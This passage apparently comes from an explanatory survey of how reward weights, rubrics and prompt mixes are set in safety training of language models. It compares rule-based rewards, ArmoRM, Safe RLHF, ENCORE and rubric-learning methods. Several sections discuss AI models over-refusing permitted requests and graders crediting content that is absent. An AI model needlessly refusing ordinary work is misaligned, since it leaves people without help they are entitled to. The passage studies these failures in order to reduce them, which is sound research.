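A developer who sees that drop might retrain the checker on fresh replies, which now contain almost no examples of the failure the checker should detect. In a test on short texts labelled for emotion, a checker retrained with only eight such examples reached an AUC of 0.545 on the requirement it was meant to check, even though the labels were correct. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on the failures it is meant to catch and keeping those failures in the retraining data.

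Refitting the weights only on a trained model's new replies can weaken a penalty that is still needed. If a model trained with rule-based rewards has stopped producing disallowed content, no pair of its new replies would require a penalty for that content, and weight decay would shrink the penalty toward zero. OpenAI's procedure makes this easy to avoid because it can generate bad replies on request, including ones the trained model no longer writes.

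## What fitting automates and what designers still decide

A developer who refits a reward after training has to decide which bad replies to keep in the data. The fit can't make this decision, because weights can only be judged against the examples the developer chooses. Someone also has to choose the margin. In the earlier malware example, a margin of 1 required the two weights to differ by 2.2, and a margin of 2 would have required 3.2. The optimisation finds the required difference only after someone has supplied the ranking and the margin.

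### Who makes each decision

The table compares one method for each of the four ways of fitting weights. ENCORE represents the statistical methods because its developers tested it on safety rules.

| Decision | Rule-based rewards | ArmoRM | Safe RLHF | ENCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is unsafe | Authors of the written policy | Annotators of one safety dataset | Designers list 14 harm categories, annotators apply them | GPT-4, which wrote the rules |
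| Which scores exist | Researchers write 21 propositions | Designers, from eight rating datasets | Designers: one for help, one for harm | Researchers pick ten of GPT-4's rules |
| Which reply ranks higher, and in whose view | Policy authors, through the rules | Annotators and GPT-4 | Annotators, separately for help and harm | No target ranking |
| Margin or limit | Designers: a margin of 1 | None | Designers: an average cost of 0, later −3 | None |
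| Weights | Fitted to rankings | Fitted, different for each prompt | Adjusted during training | Computed from entropy |
| Mix of prompts | Designers | Designers, from ten preference datasets | Designers, who add attack prompts | Designers, from two safety datasets |
| Grader or scoring model | Designers: a helpful-only model | Designers: an 8B reward model | Designers train a cost model on the labels | Designers: Llama 3 70B |
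| Test of success | Designers: safe replies and answered requests | Designers: RewardBench | Designers: human and GPT-4 comparisons | Designers: RewardBench's safety section |

The weights are the only part set by an optimisation or a formula in every column. ENCORE has no target ranking, but the researchers shaped the reward in much the same way by choosing ten rules, none of which penalizes a needless refusal. AMRP works well only if the hardest score to earn is also the one the designer values most.

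The methods differ most in whose preferences count. ArmoRM's gate is trained on rankings of replies, some of them made by GPT-4. Rule-based rewards follow the preferences of the people who wrote the policy, but only on matters that the propositions cover. The helpfulness score still comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so if two answers get the same proposition scores, the annotators' preferences determine which one gets the higher reward.

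Designers still have to weigh unsafe replies against over-refusals when they choose a test, even though fitting seemed to remove that trade-off. OpenAI's F1 score, for example, counts the two equally.

### The mix of prompts

Changing the training prompts can make a model refuse more often even if the reward stays the same. Suppose the model can't tell whether a certain kind of request is dangerous. Refusing earns 2 points more than answering if the policy requires a refusal, and 2 points less if it requires an answer. If the training prompts of this kind are evenly split, refusing and answering earn the same on average. Refusing earns an average of 0.67 points more than answering if two thirds of the prompts require a refusal, and 0.67 points less if only one third do.

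Mu and colleagues saw this effect in their medium-sized models. When they varied only the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to prompts that the model should answer, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Training on more of the safety prompts made the model safer but also slightly more likely to over-refuse, and it improved the style of refusals most of all.

The researchers also changed the mix to improve the model's soft refusals, which were poor in style with the default settings. Prompts that called for soft refusals had been only about a quarter as common as prompts that the model should answer. Making the two about equally common improved the style without making the other safety measures worse, and it didn't require changing a weight or a proposition.

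Whether a mix of prompts is equal depends on who or what labels them. The main experiment used 2,679 training prompts for hard refusals and 2,679 for answers, according to human labels. But the rule-based reward relied on an automatic classifier, which labeled 2,537 as hard refusals and 2,855 as answers. The researchers knew about the mismatch but left the prompts as they were so that every model would train on the same mix. The mismatch may have tilted the rule-based model slightly toward answering.

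### The work that people still do

OpenAI's method saves a great deal of labelling. For the human-data model, annotators rated four replies per prompt, or about 27,000 replies if they covered all 6,700 prompts. For the rule-based model, researchers labelled 518 replies. Of these, 268 were replies to prompts that called for an answer, 132 to hard-refusal prompts and 118 to soft-refusal prompts.

Each of those labels took more work than a single rating, because the researchers judged each proposition separately. If they judged only the propositions that the reward uses for each response type, they made about 7,600 yes-or-no judgments. They also tuned the grader's instructions by hand, one proposition at a time, often over several rounds.

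Testing required more labels. Researchers assigned a policy category to each of the 1,338 prompts in the automatic evaluation. In the human evaluation, they judged three models' replies to 353 prompts.

This count leaves out human work that the method assumes is already done. Annotators must have compared replies for helpfulness, a moderation model must be able to find unsafe prompts, and the relevant stakeholders must have agreed on a written policy. Mu and colleagues call the design of that policy "out of scope for this work", although every target ranking depends on it.

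Rule-based rewards also change who makes the judgments. Collecting good human comparisons involves many annotators and weekly audits of their labels. With rules, a small research team writes the propositions, labels the replies, tunes the grader and judges the results. The team members know the policy better than most annotators would, but a mistake or preference they share could pass every check.

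### Criteria learned from preferences

Language models can take over some of this work, such as writing the criteria. ENCORE's ten rules came from rules that GPT-4 wrote using general sources rather than people's choices between replies.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from those choices. For each pair of replies, a language model proposes criteria that could explain why one is better. A judge then uses them to pick the better reply. If it picks the wrong one, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times. From the resulting criteria, the method selects those whose meanings overlap as little as possible, and stops when new ones add almost nothing.

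This took only 70 pairs and produced about 60 criteria. An 8B Qwen3 judge scored 80.9 percent on RewardBench 2 with the criteria and 74.4 percent without them. A single-score reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2 percent. Learned criteria didn't always beat handwritten ones. With a 32B judge, instructions that people had written for another benchmark scored 83.2 percent and the learned criteria scored 82.3 percent, although the learned criteria did better on average across four benchmarks.

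The method still learns from preference labels, so if annotators favored replies with a US suicide hotline, the language model might turn that preference into a criterion. A person could then read the criterion and delete it. Xie and colleagues see this as the main advantage over a reward model whose preferences are hidden in its parameters.

Seventy pairs may also miss rare dangers. If a safety problem decides one pair in 100, there is about an even chance that the 70 include no such pair. The researchers acknowledge that criteria learned from general chat may not suit adversarial safety. On RM-Bench, the criteria improved accuracy by 2.0 points when refusing was right and hardly changed it when answering was right.

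*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same approach to image generation and also keeps only criteria that reproduce the original preference label. These criteria increased the judges' agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 points. When the method trains an image model, designers still set the reward for the better of two images and the penalty for the worse one.

### Rubrics that change during training

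The method from Rezaei and colleagues adds criteria while the model trains. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini writes about eight new criteria and gives each a positive whole-number weight based on how it compares with the existing criteria. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat replies, the trained model's win rate rose from 46.4 percent with human-written criteria alone to 55.0 percent with the additions. Scores on new prompts with human-written rubrics rose by only about 2 points.

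People first wrote about 49,000 criteria for the 3,364 training prompts and another 11,000 for the test prompts. The trained model did worse on seven of nine measures with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from scratch than with the human-written ones.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the additions with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete set of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them. If $g$ is the direction of a training step, then

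$$\|g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\|\;\le\;c\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missing}}|w_i|$$

where $c$ depends on the model being trained. The possible error therefore grows with the total weight of the missing criteria. But the bound presupposes a true set of criteria with true weights, and it helps only if the new criteria belong to that set. If o3-mini adds a criterion that the designers wouldn't endorse, the reward may get worse.

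Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, change the wording and weights of existing criteria. Their method, from October 2026, responds to a fault they found in graders. When they removed the content that a criterion required, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for it in 82.0 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. MetaRubric therefore has the grader check separately whether the required content is there. Between training stages, a language model also rewords unclear criteria, and a formula updates the weights:

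$$w=\omega\,e^{\tau},\qquad \tau\;\leftarrow\;\tau+\eta\,(L-\bar L)$$

Each criterion belongs to one of four severity classes, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication" (something a reply must not do). The class sets the base weight $\omega$. $L$ is the failure rate for a group of similar criteria, $\bar L$ is the average across groups, and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose a must-have criterion has a base weight of 4, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the model fails 60 percent of the criteria in its group while the average is 40 percent. Then $\tau$ rises by 0.1 and the weight becomes 4.42.

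Without further limits, this rule, like AMRP, would lower the weight on a serious prohibition that the model rarely broke. Fan and Yoon prevent this by requiring comparable criteria to keep their order of severity. People set that order in advance, and training changes only how far apart the weights are. But the order applies only to single criteria, so several must-have criteria together could still outweigh one contraindication.

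On HealthBench, physicians wrote the initial criteria and their point values. MetaRubric accepts a new wording of a criterion only if it keeps the original requirement and improves agreement with a reference panel. The complete method scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than ordinary GRPO on the hardest HealthBench conversations. For one of the three models, a different variant of GRPO scored slightly higher than MetaRubric (13.3 versus 13.0), so the gain over ordinary GRPO doesn't show that adapting the rubric is the best way to improve. Each result comes from a single training run.

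### Language models that set priorities

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) introduces CARE, a method for emotional support conversations that trains a model to set the weights as well as write the criteria. The designers fixed three dimensions: understanding the user's situation, acknowledging the user's feelings and helping the user move forward. At each turn, the 8B generator divides a total weight of 1 among them and writes criteria for each.

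The generator first learns from 1,500 rubrics written by a language model, then from 2,800 pairs of replies that people compared. It earns a higher reward if its rubric favors the reply people preferred. After this training, acknowledging feelings had the largest weight early in a conversation, but understanding the situation overtook it at about the eighth turn.

These priorities had a large effect. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, a 7B model trained with CARE scored 91.4 on a test of supportive conversation. The score was 64.2 when the three dimensions had equal weights and 41.6 with the learned weights but a fixed set of criteria, so the criteria mattered even more.

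However, the rubrics match human preferences only roughly. On 166 new pairs, they favored the reply that people preferred in 59.4 percent of cases and the other reply in 29.1 percent. Before training, the generator's rubrics had favored the preferred reply in 49.3 percent. Safety isn't one of the three dimensions, so the generator can't give it its own weight. Huang and colleagues call for separate escalation policies and human oversight in high-risk conversations.

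Language models can also propose an entire reward, as *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) shows with simulated robots. A language model writes small reward components, each for one aspect of a task, and suggests weights. The method then adjusts the weights according to how closely each component tracked the robot's performance in earlier training. With the suggested weights left unadjusted, performance on three tasks averaged 63.9 percent of the full method's. Most of the loss came from stacking blocks, where the figure was 14 percent, compared with 94 and 84 percent on the other two tasks.

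MLREF needs a measure of task performance before it starts, such as how well a robot stacks blocks. Safety training has no neutral measure of this kind. To use MLREF there, a developer would have to adjust the weights according to a measure like OpenAI's F1 score, and so would first have to decide how bad an over-refusal is compared with an unsafe reply.

AI systems might also take over the search for good margins, limits and prompt mixes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares how efficiently models and human experts design AI research experiments when the research problems are fixed in advance. Models are still worse than people at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between pairs of safety research proposals, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with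 one another an estimated 77 percent of the time.

### Where the value judgment ends up

Critics can argue that fitting only moves the value judgment somewhere else. A designer who fits the weight for harmlessness, instead of openly setting it to 3, still expresses the same priority, but through rankings, labels, limits and prompts, which can make the result look more objective than it is. Methods in which language models write the criteria or set the weights also keep the judgment, but move it into preference pairs, physicians' rubrics or a measure of success.

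Supporters can accept all this and reply that the designers' judgment is easier to state, check and revise when it goes into rankings instead of weights. It is easier to explain why a brief refusal should rank above a lecture than why style should have a weight of 0.3. Developers can also check a ranking before they train a model, as OpenAI does by counting how often its reward ranks a worse reply first. When Mu and colleagues improved the grader's instructions, the change applied to all replies immediately, whereas new instructions for annotators could mean discarding old data or collecting it again.

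The supporters' argument is stronger for some methods than for others. Suppose a developer decides that refusals should no longer include an apology. With rule-based rewards, the developer changes the rules for hard refusals, generates new example replies, refits the weights in minutes and trains the model again. ArmoRM has no score for apologies, so the developer would have to add one and find preference pairs in which it matters. With Safe RLHF, annotators would need new instructions and have to rank replies again. With ENCORE, the developer could add a rule against apologies, but its weight would depend on its entropy, however important the developer considered it.

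Some of these choices are easy to state but hard to check. A limit on average cost, for example, doesn't show how many replies will be unsafe. Rubrics that change during training are also harder to check than fixed ones. Fan and Yoon retrained the original model with MetaRubric's final rubric, which they kept fixed. The score on the hardest HealthBench conversations rose from 8.8 to 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the complete method. The final rubric thus reproduced only 5 percent of the gain, and about 21 percent on a test with dental X-rays. An auditor who read every criterion and weight in that rubric would still not know what had produced the model's behavior. The auditor would also need the earlier versions and the replies that led to each change.

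The mix of prompts needs a similar record. It affects how often a model refuses and is one of the designers' more important decisions, but it doesn't appear in the written policy or the fitted weights.
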